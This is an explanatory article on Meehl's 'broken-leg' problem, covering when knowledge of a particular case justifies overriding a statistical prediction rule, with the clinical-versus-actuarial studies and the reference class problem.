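# Broken-leg cases: when knowledge of the particular case should override a statistical rule

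## Clinical judgment, statistical rules and Meehl's example

In a broken-leg case, a person has good reason to set aside a well-tested statistical forecast because of a fact about the particular case that the forecast leaves out. The name comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl (1920–2003). In the 1950s Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then a doctor who reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who heard the report would set the formula aside. Real cases are seldom so clear. A parole board or an admissions dean often knows something that the formula omits, and has to judge whether it justifies overriding the formula or only seems to. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence by extending past trends face the same choice when a new training method arrives.

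Meehl took up psychology to become a psychotherapist and had Freudian training, but he studied at the University of Minnesota. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008), in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, describe most of the psychologists there as strongly sceptical of Freudian theory and devoted to measurement. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl asked whether clinical judgment or a statistical rule is more often right when forecasting from a set of facts.

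### Two ways to reach a forecast

One way is to use a statistical rule, a fixed procedure, fitted to past cases with known outcomes, that turns facts about a new case into a forecast. Meehl also called this method "actuarial", after the tables insurers use to price risk, or simply "the formula". A rule can be very simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois parole board, listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He marked each fact as favourable or unfavourable and counted the favourable ones. Past cases then showed how often men with each count offended again. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

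The other way is clinical judgment, in which a person makes a forecast by combining the facts in their head. It is called "clinical" because of where Meehl worked, but the term covers any profession and includes a committee that talks a case through. An override is when someone who has a rule's forecast replaces it with their own in a particular case.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish the kind of data used in a prediction from the way the data are combined. Besides test scores, a statistical rule can use impressions such as a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn", as long as the same entry always counts in the same way. In 1941 Wittman used a 30-item scale of this sort to forecast how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Many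 of the items were psychiatric impressions, such as whether a patient's character was more "anal" or more "oral". The psychiatric staff also made forecasts, at a conference before treatment began. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90% and the staff for 52%. Among the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The impressions evidently contained useful information, which the staff used poorly when they made forecasts in the usual way.

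### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives the clinician and the rule the same facts, since otherwise a better forecast may only reflect better information. Grove and Meehl found no study that gave the rule more data than the person, and in most studies the person had everything the rule used and something extra. This makes a win for the clinician harder to interpret but does not weaken a win for the rule. Katsikopoulos and colleagues see a bias in the rule's favour, because whoever built the rule had often picked out the useful predictors beforehand, while the clinician had to find them in a thick file. That is a plausible explanation of why the extra information helped clinicians so little, but a weaker defence of them, because sifting a file is part of the skill they claim.

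A rule must also be tested on new cases. Weights chosen to fit one sample also fit its chance features, so some of the apparent accuracy disappears with new people. In an example from Meehl's book, reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a crude index correlated .62 with the outcome in the sample from which researchers had derived it, and .52 in a new sample of 47 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The judges whose ratings went into the index made their own forecasts from the same interviews and did no better than chance. Meehl conceded that some of the early studies had not tested their rules on new cases. He thought a second defect partly offset this one. In eight of the studies, the rule's weights came from judgment or another inefficient method, so those rules were probably less accurate than they could have been.

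Finally, both sides should forecast every case. Burgess compared his count with the opinions of prison psychiatrists, who could mark a man as doubtful instead of making a forecast. By Meehl's figures, two of the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. Meehl scored the study in favour of the count because the psychiatrists had left out an unknown number of hard cases. Recht, using ten favourable factors as the cut-off, gives the count 86% on success and 51% on failure. On those figures too, the count is at least as accurate as either psychiatrist.

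### The professor at the cinema

Meehl first used the example in the 1954 book. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg, so the clinician lowers the estimate to nearly zero. Meehl's 1957 article *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* gives the fuller version. A sociologist's equation predicts cinema-going from a person's age, academic specialty and introversion score, and it gives a probability of .90 that Professor X will go tonight. The family doctor then says that Professor X has a broken leg, and no sensible sociologist would still rely on the equation.

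Meehl then asked why the equation had no term for broken legs. The sociologist had properly built it from 500 cases and checked it on another 250, but broken legs are rare, and none of the 750 people had one. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a broken leg on a given evening. A sample of 750 would contain no such person about 93% of the time, and a sample that did contain one would hardly be enough to estimate the effect of a broken leg. Any rule fitted to a sample of practical size will have gaps like this, however carefully it is built.

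The details of the example vary between tellings. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, the formula predicts a person's weekly attendance at the cinema, and the injury is a fractured femur in a cast. In every version the injury is rare, beyond dispute and clearly enough to prevent an evening out, whereas most reasons for doubting a formula are much weaker.

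### How the comparisons came out

In 1954 Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinician or better. The exception, a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, contained inflated statistics, and Grove and Meehl say that Meehl should have scored it as a tie. Nearly all the forecasts concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis, and Meehl thought it too early to generalize broadly.

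By 1957 the count had reached 27 studies. The formula did better in 17 and tied in the other 10. Two much larger reviews followed. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies, in fields from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) searched 56 years of research on forecasts by mental health practitioners and found 67 studies. The table's row for this second review covers the 48 comparisons in its strictest sample.

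| Review | Comparisons | Rule better | About equal | Person better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meehl, 1957 | 27 | 63% | 37% | none |
| Grove and colleagues, 2000 | 136 | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

The results depend a good deal on what counts as a tie. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that turn out right, and Grove's team counted a study as favoring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. They counted anything smaller as a tie.

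A study of college grades by Theodore Sarbin is an example of such a tie. A clerk put two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation for each of 162 freshmen at Minnesota. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers as well as further tests, an eight-page form, an interviewer's notes and a meeting with the student. For women, the equation's forecasts correlated .70 with first-term grades and the counsellors' .69; for men, the figures were .45 and .35. Meehl treats the two methods as equal in his book, while Grove and Meehl call the gap for men significant. Even if the methods are treated as equal, the counsellors' extra information did not make their forecasts more accurate than the equation's, and it cost money to collect. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as a supervised clerk with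 a formula, and for this reason Grove and Meehl would count ties in favour of the rule.

In their strictest sample, Ægisdóttir and colleagues estimated that statistical methods were on average 13% more accurate than clinical judgment. That gain is worthwhile over thousands of decisions, but it is small enough that a single practitioner, who rarely learns how cases ended, could go a whole career without noticing it.

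Grove's team had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better than statistical rules, but the eight studies in which clinicians won had no field or profession in common. Grove and Meehl attributed those results to a combination of chance and the clinicians' extra information. Training and experience made little or no difference, but the type of evidence did. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that clinicians fell further behind the rules when they had interviews to draw on, and less far behind when they had medical data.

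*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (*PLOS ONE*, 2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors in medical diagnosis mostly to different thresholds for calling a case positive. A doctor who sends more patients for tests will miss fewer illnesses but raise more false alarms. Whether that doctor is worse than the rule depends on how bad each kind of error is, so counting how many comparisons each one wins cannot show which is better.

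None of this has weakened the general finding much. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on Meehl's work, his early conclusion "has stood up extremely well".

### What the counts leave open

Nearly all of these studies compared a person's forecasts with a rule's, but the broken-leg question is whether a rule does better when a person may occasionally override it. Wittman's psychiatrists did much worse than the scale when they forecast every patient, but they might still have improved on it by changing only three or four of its forecasts. The tallies give no evidence either way. There were early hints, such as Melton's study of college counsellors, who tended to do slightly worse than the equation even when they knew its forecast, but most of the work on overrides came later.

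The counts also describe the typical clinician. Only five of the studies in Meehl's first review scored clinicians individually. In Melton's study, 11 of 14 counsellors were less accurate than the equation, and the other three beat it by margins that chance could explain. In a small comparison at Harvard in 1936, the formula ranked second, behind one of three members of the freshman dean's office. Someone usually ranks first in a group of that size, and Meehl wanted studies over time to find out whether the same people stayed first. Without such a record, Grove and Meehl see no grounds for a clinician to claim to be an exception.

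Recht offers a reason why the results are so uniform. Suppose a group of people look alike in the data and 90% of them go to the cinema. A rule that forecasts "goes" for everyone in the group is right 90% of the time. A person who sees only the same data and forecasts "stays at home" for one in ten, on a hunch unrelated to the outcome, is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 82%. When the data cannot distinguish between members of a group, the best policy is to make the same forecast for all of them, and past frequencies show which forecast that should be. Recht concludes that statistical rules win almost by definition when there are only a few possible outcomes, the facts are in a form that a machine can read, the future resembles the past, and forecasts are scored by averages.

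A broken leg gets round this argument because it is private information, meaning a fact that the person deciding knows but the rule leaves out. It splits a group that had looked uniform, so the person who knows of it can tell this case from the others without guessing. That person's predictions can still be scored by their average accuracy. Meehl allowed that a clinician might have a gift for noticing the unusual, but added that once the clinician has turned such a hunch into a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially". If someone often reports broken legs, we can count how many times the professor went to the cinema anyway.

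If genuine broken-leg cases turn up once in 10,000 forecasts, a person who catches every one of them raises the hit rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, which no study of a few hundred cases could detect. The comparisons are therefore compatible with the view that some overrides are plainly right, but they are much harder to reconcile with the confidence of professionals who find a reason to depart from the formula in every third case.

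### Why "use both" does not settle it

Grove and Meehl argue that a decision-maker must choose between statistics and judgment when the two disagree, although many practitioners say the contest is needless because they use both. In Grove and Meehl's example, an equation predicts that Jones, an applicant to dental school, will succeed, while the dean's committee has read the same file and expects Jones to struggle. The school cannot both admit and reject Jones, and in most fields the two methods disagree in a sizable share of cases. Grove and Meehl quote the statistician Maurice Kendall on the well-meaning citizens who, told that some people think the earth turns from east to west and others from west to east, would suggest that it does a little of each, or perhaps does not rotate at all. Grove and Meehl do accept combining the methods in research, where ideas come from case histories as well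 as from data, and where a clinician's observation may suggest a new term for the equation.

A more careful version of the reply is that clinicians should generally follow the formula but depart from it when the case demands. This policy is coherent, and the broken-leg example supports it. But it is a third procedure, alongside the formula alone and clinical judgment alone, and its hit rate depends largely on how often its users think a case demands a departure.

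Meehl answered the question in his 1957 title by saying that we will mostly use our heads, because most decisions have no formula. When a formula exists and our heads disagree with it, he wrote, we should go with our heads if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very, very seldom.

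## What makes a fact a broken leg

Meehl's advice helps only people who can tell which cases are as clear as a broken leg. Most people who notice something unusual about a case think it is that clear. In the same 1957 article, Meehl listed four features of the professor's injury that together justify ignoring the equation.

### The four marks

A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check. Its link to the outcome is nearly perfect and rests on a huge body of experience. Its effect does not depend on the other factors in the case, and inferring the outcome from it requires no doubtful theory. The example also assumes that the formula leaves the fact out and that the fact contradicts the formula's forecast. If the equation had given the professor a 10% chance of going to the cinema, the broken leg would only have confirmed the forecast.

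Checking the fact matters because any mistake in it carries over to the override. A second doctor who examines the leg will find the same fracture, and Grove and Meehl observe that anyone can verify a hip cast by looking at it.

The evidence for the near-perfect link comes from outside the sociologist's sample, in which nobody had a broken leg. People with broken legs do not walk to work or go dancing either, and Grove and Meehl stress that this knowledge is not tied to any particular question such as cinema-going. A fact that is missing from the formula's data can therefore have far more evidence behind it than the formula has. The severity of the injury matters, because someone with a minor fracture and crutches can still see a film. Grove and Meehl's version rules this out by specifying a hip cast.

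Two factors interact, in the statistical sense, when the effect of one depends on the other. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, give the example of a diet that takes off half a pound a week and an exercise plan that takes off three quarters. The two interact if someone who does both loses more than the combined pound and a quarter. A broken leg keeps both keen and reluctant filmgoers at home, so the forecaster doesn't have to weigh it against the professor's age or introversion. People do this kind of weighing badly. In a passage that Bishop and Trout quote, Meehl compared weighing facts in the head to looking at a heap of groceries and guessing that it comes to about $17.

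The inference uses no theory beyond what every adult knows about legs. Grove and Meehl add that people with different training do not dispute it. A psychoanalyst and a behaviourist would both expect the professor to stay in.

### The veteran Jones

Meehl contrasted the professor with a veteran named Jones. A formula gives a forecast of .75 for Jones, but a clinician wants to depart from it because Jones supposedly has a problem with mother-figures. As in the professor's case, the clinician points to something about the person that the formula omits, but here it has none of the four marks.

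One clinician might infer that a patient has a problem with mother-figures, and another might not. Even agreement between them would prove little. Bishop and Trout describe a 1967 experiment by the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman on a test in which patients draw a person. Clinicians who used the test believed, for example, that paranoid patients drew large eyes, although no such relationship exists. The Chapmans randomly paired 45 drawings by hospital patients with six diagnoses and showed each pair to psychology students for 30 seconds. The students reported almost the same links that clinicians claimed to have found in practice, apparently because both groups saw what they expected to see.

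There is also no large body of experience about how people with Jones's supposed problem turn out. If the problem is common among veterans, many people in the formula's sample had it too, and the .75 already reflects their outcomes. Its effect would presumably vary with its severity and with the people Jones has to deal with, so the clinician would still have to weigh it against everything else in the file.

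The inference also depends on psychoanalytic theory, which clinicians of different schools dispute. Bishop and Trout recall a similar theory, which blamed autism in infants on rejection by the mother. Its evidence was that parents of autistic children could remember times when they had not accepted the child. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, explain that such accounts are persuasive because an observer who starts from a known outcome can usually find earlier events that seem to explain it, while overlooking people with the same history who turned out differently.

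### Exceptions written into the rule

A rule can include some of its own exceptions as stop items, which are questions whose answers can settle the forecast regardless of the rest of the calculation. The sociologist could ask whether a person is physically unable to leave the house, and forecast an evening at home whenever the answer is yes. The sociologist doesn't need to estimate a weight for this item from the sample, because its effect is already clear from ordinary experience.

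A psychologist who built a rule to predict reoffending by people convicted of child sexual abuse told Bishop and Trout that users should always correct the rule if it gave a dead offender any chance of reoffending. Adding a question about whether the offender is alive would make this correction automatic. Death would then stop being a broken leg for that rule, but it would still be one for any rule without the question.

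No list of stop items can be complete, because there is no end to the possible intervening events. Even ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, and Grove and Meehl note that insurers do not find it worthwhile to calculate a table for every combination. They also warn against dismissing exceptions because each one is rare. If 200 facts each applied to one person in 10,000, and no one had two of them, 2% of cases would be exceptions.

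A broadly worded stop item catches many of these facts at once. For example, a question about being unable to leave the house covers a fracture, an arrest and a quarantine order. But somebody must decide what "unable" means, and a loose reading would let people override the rule whenever they wanted. Bishop and Trout recommend building proven exceptions into the rule, as long as the rule stays easy to use.

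### Five things that can look like a broken leg

Suppose a clerk types a prisoner's age as 62 instead of 26. An officer who corrects the age and reruns the calculation has not overridden the rule, because the forecast still comes from it. The officer would be wrong to treat the error as a reason to replace the rule's forecast with a personal estimate.

A clinician may also notice a useful predictor that the rule lacks. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of Pennsylvania parolees in which interviewers had rated each offender's potential for assault. Among those convicted of new crimes, the ratings correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime, while a simple record of past heroin use correlated .45. Heroin use occurs often enough for researchers to measure its effect, so it belongs in the rule, with a weight estimated from data, rather than being a reason for interviewers to override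 the forecast for every heroin user.

Dawes once tested whether such facts justify exceptions. The psychology department at the University of Oregon planned to use grades and test scores to screen out weak applicants for graduate study before the admissions committee saw them. Dawes told the committee that the screening had begun, but secretly sent it any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a strength that the scores did not reflect. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, an applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength. The test shows how easily a strength can seem exceptional to someone reading one file at a time, but it measured only the committee's opinion, not how the applicants would have done as students.

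A population may also have changed since researchers fitted the rule to it. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. A broken leg makes the forecast wrong for one person and leaves the rule sound for everyone else, whereas a change in the population can make it wrong for the whole group. Overriding a few cases leaves that fault in place. Dawes and colleagues would test for the change and refit the rule. Let D be 0 for cases before the suspected change and 1 for cases after it, and fit the equation

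y = a + bx + cD + d(D × x)

to both sets of cases. The predictor x then has the weight b before the change and b + d after it. If d is clearly different from zero, the old weight is out of date.

When there are few new cases, a partial adjustment may work better than a complete one. The statistician Donald Rubin combined college grades and admission test scores to predict students' performance at 82 law schools over three years. He took the weights estimated from each school's own data and moved them part of the way towards the average for all the schools. The forecasts were generally better than those from the school's own weights of the previous year, and better than those from the overall average.

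Sometimes people must decide whether to use a rule on a new population before they have any outcome data from it. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a 12-item rule for predicting violent reoffending, came mainly from research on violent psychiatric patients in Canada and later worked for other offenders too. Bishop and Trout ask whether to use it in India, where they knew of no test of it. The rule might well be less accurate there, but clinical judgment might be too. If time allowed, they would first compare the two on local cases. Otherwise they would trust the rule, because it has done better than clinical judgment in comparable settings. This seems right unless there is a specific reason to think the new setting reduces the rule's accuracy more than the clinician's.

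People can also accept a forecast but reject the recommendation based on it, because they weigh the possible errors differently. Suppose a rule gives a patient with chest pain a 6% chance of a heart attack and recommends sending the patient home. If the doctor thinks a missed heart attack is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the doctor should admit anyone whose chance exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The doctor has no extra information about this patient, so the cut-off should be lowered for all patients. Recht observes that a judge or a family doctor often considers benefits that average scores leave out. Such benefits can justify a different decision without making the forecast wrong.

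Strong theory can also justify a forecast without any statistics about similar cases. Meehl's example was the first atomic bomb. Physicists had no record of earlier atomic explosions, but they had good reason to expect the bomb to explode. Their theory had passed demanding tests elsewhere, and they could measure the materials they applied it to. The broken-leg prediction is almost the opposite, since it rests on endless experience and hardly any theory. Jones's clinician, like the physicists, reasons from a theory to an individual case, but has neither a theory as well tested nor a comparable way to measure Jones's state of mind.

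Medicine has examples in between. Bishop and Trout call a rule "grounded" when a theory explains why it works. One such rule estimates the extent of a prostate cancer from a blood test, a grading of tissue samples, an MRI scan and the patient's age. Doctors understand well why each of these except age helps predict the cancer's extent. An expert with such knowledge can sometimes tell when a case calls for a different forecast, and Bishop and Trout accept that experts have improved on grounded rules this way. For most items in the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, no well-confirmed theory explains why they add to its accuracy, so a user has much less basis for deciding where it fails.

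### Three routes to beating a rule

In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl named three ways a clinician might in principle beat a statistical rule: reasoning from a theory, noticing a rare fact that the rule leaves out, or recognizing a complex pattern that the rule does not capture, as people recognize a face. The broken leg is an example of the second, which takes the least skill in prediction, because once a doctor has reported the fracture, a clerk can draw the conclusion as well as a psychologist can.

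There is little evidence that clinicians gain much from seeing patterns when they forecast from coded facts. Dawes and colleagues describe research that divides a person's judgments into random inconsistency, a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, and a consistent remainder. Any skill at seeing patterns should show up in the remainder, but only the weighted-sum part correlates with outcomes. When Grove and Meehl set aside one very large study in their review, formulas that allowed for interactions had hit rates only about two percentage points higher than those that did not. There may be few useful patterns for anyone to find in these fields.

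Human judgment once seemed to have a more secure role in interpreting images and free text. In 1986 Meehl described machine recognition of printed characters as barely functional, but Recht points out that language models can now process detailed medical records. A rule that uses such records might account for a fracture before any clinician mentions it.

### Testing the definition

Whether a fact counts as a broken leg depends on the outcome being predicted. A sprained wrist is as easy to verify as a broken leg, and drawing conclusions from it takes no more theory. But it doesn't count when the forecast is that someone will go to the cinema, because people with sprained wrists still go. It would come much closer to counting if the forecast were that a violinist will perform tonight.

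A rumour that the professor is in a cast would justify overriding the rule if it were true, but nobody has checked it. The sensible response is to telephone the doctor. If that is impossible, the rumour still deserves some weight. Someone who thought it as likely to be true as false would lower the forecast from .90 to about .45, whereas the doctor's report would lower it nearly to zero.

The parolee who becomes terminally ill is harder to classify. Medical records can establish the diagnosis, but doctors are often unsure how long a patient will live. A parolee who is unconscious in a hospice will not commit a burglary, which makes the case almost as clear as that of the dead offender, but one who has a year to live and can still walk may commit several. The effect also depends on the offence, since a person confined to bed can commit fraud by telephone, and on whether the rule forecasts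 reoffending within three months or three years. The fact that a particular parolee can no longer do what the rule predicts may therefore count as a broken leg, but the diagnosis alone does not.

| Fact | Outcome | Checkable | Near-perfect link | Independent of other factors | No doubtful theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg in a hip cast | Cinema visit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jones's problem with mother-figures | Jones's outcome | No | No | No | No |
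| Sprained wrist | Cinema visit | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Rumour of a cast | Cinema visit | Not yet checked | If true | If true | Yes |
| Terminal illness, still mobile | New offence | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Whether all four marks are necessary

By 1996 Meehl was using a shorter test. Grove and Meehl say that the broken-leg case relies on "two near certainties": the fact itself and its correlation with the outcome. They mention the absence of disputed theory as part of what makes the correlation so secure, and they do not list independence from other factors as a separate condition.

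Independence largely follows from a near-perfect link. Suppose that only 1% of people with a leg in a hip cast go to the cinema on a given evening. The members of any group that makes up a tenth of these people can have at most a 10% chance of going, even if nobody outside the group goes. A strong exception is possible only in a small group, such as film critics who have a wheelchair and a review due. Independence is still useful as a separate mark because it is a reminder to ask whether the professor belongs to such a group.

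The requirements about experience and theory both concern the grounds for trusting the link. A strong theory can make up for a lack of direct experience, as the atomic bomb shows, so a huge number of past cases is not strictly necessary. Jones's clinician has neither theory nor experience to support the link. The requirement that others can check the fact is harder to give up, because a fact offered as a one-off exception has no record of how well it predicts, while a subjective rating inside a rule builds one up.

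Of Meehl's criteria, the demand for a near-perfect link is the most open to challenge. Suppose a formula gives someone a 55% chance of going out, and good evidence about an omitted fact lowers the chance to 40%. A forecast that the person will stay in now has a 60% chance of being right, even though the fact is far from decisive. Meehl's criteria are therefore too strict for someone who weighs evidence perfectly. Bishop and Trout are slightly less strict, asking for documented reasons to believe that the fact is a powerful predictor. In practice their advice is hardly more permissive, because they think people should resist overriding the formula "well beyond what intuitively seems reasonable".

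The case for a high bar is that people do not weigh evidence perfectly. Grove and Meehl argue that when a clinician and a rule make the same yes-or-no forecast, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their hit rates must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would have the higher hit rate overall, but in studies comparing the two they generally do not.

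But many disagreements don't involve a supposed broken leg. Clinicians also depart from a formula because they weight the same facts badly or inconsistently, and Grove and Meehl concede that these errors could hide a smaller number of good overrides. Suppose that of 100 disagreements, ten are deliberate exceptions and 90 come from poor weighting. If the clinician is right in nine of the ten and 36 of the 90, the clinician is right 45 times and the formula 55 times. Someone who followed the formula except in the ten deliberate cases would be right 63 times. Clinicians who gave up only their deliberate exceptions would do worse than before, with 37 correct.

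Grove and Meehl therefore suggested teaching clinicians to follow the formula and to set a high threshold for overriding it. They called the success of deliberate overrides a very important research question, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had addressed it.

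## Why an unusual fact can outweigh a statistic

It is obvious that a professor with a leg in a cast will stay at home, but less obvious why one fact about one person should outweigh a well-tested equation. Some steps in the reasoning are easy to defend, while others raise problems that philosophers of probability still dispute.

### The argument for an override

A forecaster who applies a group's rate to one of its members uses what the philosopher Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls the statistical syllogism: this is an A, an A is very probably a B, so this is a B. Dropped objects usually fall, so someone who drops a set of keys reasonably expects them to hit the ground, even though a tornado could carry them upwards.

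Reasoning of this kind is defeasible, meaning that new information can force a person to give up the conclusion while keeping all the premises. Someone who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan in Australia, they have to give up that conclusion, but not their belief that the earlier swans were white.

The case for overriding the equation has four premises and a conclusion:

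1. Of the people who match the professor in age, academic specialty and introversion, 90% go to the cinema.
2. The professor also belongs to a narrower class, the people who match on those three items and have a leg in a cast.
3. A belief about the professor should rest on all the relevant evidence.
4. There is good reason to think that hardly anyone in the narrower class goes to the cinema.
5. So 90% is the wrong figure to use for the professor tonight.

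The conclusion does not contradict the equation, because the broad class still has a rate of 90% and the professor still belongs to it. A clinician therefore doesn't have to find a fault in a formula to depart from it, and a defender of the formula can't answer the clinician just by pointing out how well it did in tests.

### Everyone belongs to many classes

Placing the professor in the narrower class requires trusting the doctor and assuming that the leg, seen this afternoon, will still be broken tonight. People rarely notice the second assumption. Pollock argues that nobody could form a coherent picture of the world without presuming that things mostly stay as they were when last observed. That presumption is safe for a fracture, which takes weeks to heal, but much less safe for a patient's mood at a morning interview.

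But belonging to a narrower class proves very little, because everyone belongs to countless narrower classes. The professor, for example, may also belong to the class of people who match on the three items and own a green umbrella. A reference class is the group of cases whose past outcomes supply the probability for a new case. The reference class problem is that a single case belongs to many such groups, often with different rates. Suppes, in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, illustrates this with a man's chance of living another fifteen years. One figure comes from people aged between 50 and 60, and another from an age band that starts at 55. Both figures can be correct for their groups, but an insurer needs a single figure to quote the man a price.

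In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But a narrower class usually contains fewer past cases, which makes its statistics less reliable. Suppose 80% of a large group of offenders reoffend, and the group has two equal halves with true rates of 95% and 65%. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

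A forecaster who gives everyone in the group a probability of .80 scores .16 on average. One who knows the true rate for each half and uses it scores about .14. But a forecaster who has to estimate each half's rate from three past cases will often be far off, and scores about .18 on average, which is worse than ignoring the division. In this example, the narrower classes give better forecasts only when each half has at least seven past cases.

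Reichenbach's advice also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that 70% of patients in their fifties recover well from an operation, that 40% of smokers do, and that nobody has measured the rate for smokers in their fifties. If that group is small, the two known figures allow almost any recovery rate for it.

The professor's case has the same structure. The sociologist's samples contained no broken legs, so there are no statistics on people who match the professor on all three items and also have a leg in a cast. Read strictly, Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here is the class the equation already uses, so the forecast should stay at 90%. That is plainly wrong, so the reason to override the forecast has to be something other than a count of people just like the professor.

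Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main theories of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem. Critics often treat it as a flaw in only one of them, the theory that defines probability as the frequency of an outcome in a group. On the classical theory, which counts equally possible cases, a probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If probability measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, it depends on which evidence one includes. If probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, it depends on how one describes the set-up.

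Someone who treats probability as personal degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek objects that this leaves it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their actions. Hájek proposes instead to treat every probability as conditional on some description. The professor's chance given the three items and the chance given the three items and a cast are then different quantities and don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which one a person should use.

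The same dispute has come up in medicine. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should interpret a probability for an individual patient as a degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this does not address the real difficulty, because the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should shape that belief.

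*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem becomes easier when a forecaster makes many predictions at once. Suppose that one method gives each of a thousand people a 70% chance of some outcome, while another gives each of them 40%. Once the outcomes are known, at least one method will prove badly wrong about the group, and its users can correct it. A prediction about one professor on one evening offers no such check, and the article accepts that statistical tools alone cannot solve the problem for a single individual. A clinician who makes a hundred exceptions can use the results to check whether their way of classifying cases works, even if no single exception could show this.

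### All the relevant evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that anyone who applies inductive logic to a real situation must take into account all the evidence they have. This is the requirement of total evidence. It rules out ignoring the doctor's report merely because the equation has no place for it. It also explains why the forecaster may forget about the green umbrella. A fact is relevant if adding it to the rest of the evidence changes the probability:

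P(goes to the cinema | three items, cast) ≠ P(goes to the cinema | three items)

If "cast" is replaced with "green umbrella", the two sides are presumably equal.

The reoffender example gives a practical reason to accept the requirement. When a forecaster knows the true rates, dividing a group improves the average score if the subgroups' rates differ and never makes it worse. The danger is that the forecaster is wrong about the rates, as people who think they have found an exception often are.

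Nobody can follow the requirement fully. Pollock repeats a calculation by the philosopher Gilbert Harman about a person with just 300 beliefs. To know how probable one belief is given every possible combination of the others, that person would need about 10<sup>90</sup> probabilities, which exceeds one estimate of the number of particles in the universe. Pollock concludes that people cannot reason by revising a complete set of probabilities, and must instead draw provisional conclusions and withdraw them when they find a reason to. Many philosophers who favour probabilities would reply that they are describing an ideal, not a procedure. On either view, a forecaster needs judgment just to choose which few facts to consider.

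The total evidence includes the formula's forecast and the clinician's own record with earlier exceptions, which Meehl wanted someone to check. Yet clinicians sometimes appeal to total evidence as if it always favoured them, because they usually know more about the patient than the formula's users do.

### Three cases in the files

The premise most open to doubt is that the rate in the narrower class is very different from the rate in the broader class. Meehl saw that this is hard to test, because a clinician who makes an exception often points to a combination of facts so unusual that the files may hold only three earlier cases like it, too few to show whether the clinician is right.

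Suppose a formula gives a patient a 75% chance of improving, the clinician thinks only 10% of such patients improve, and one of three similar earlier patients improved. If the true rate were 75%, one or none of the three would improve about 16% of the time. If it were 10%, at least one would improve about 27% of the time. The result would not be very surprising on either view. It would be stronger evidence if all three patients had the same outcome, but a clinician can often get that result by deciding which cases count as similar after reading the files.

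Meehl argued that inductive probability, the degree to which the evidence supports a conclusion, need not be a counted frequency. If it had to be, the clinician and the professor's doctor would have almost no basis for judging what is probable. Carnap had also distinguished between probability as evidential support and probability as frequency. A juror who thinks a defendant is probably guilty, for instance, draws on what witnesses, documents and people in general are like, without having counted how often defendants facing the same evidence turned out to be guilty.

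This answer could easily be used to justify hunches, because any clinician can claim that a strong feeling about a patient is an inductive probability. Meehl's example of a strange culture shows that the clinician also needs to know how the unusual fact affects behaviour. A forecaster in an unfamiliar society where people in casts had been seen at the cinema could no longer lower the chance of a visit to nearly zero, even if the professor's leg were just as badly broken and the doctor's report just as reliable. Friends there might carry injured people to the cinema, or staying away from a film might be a serious discourtesy.

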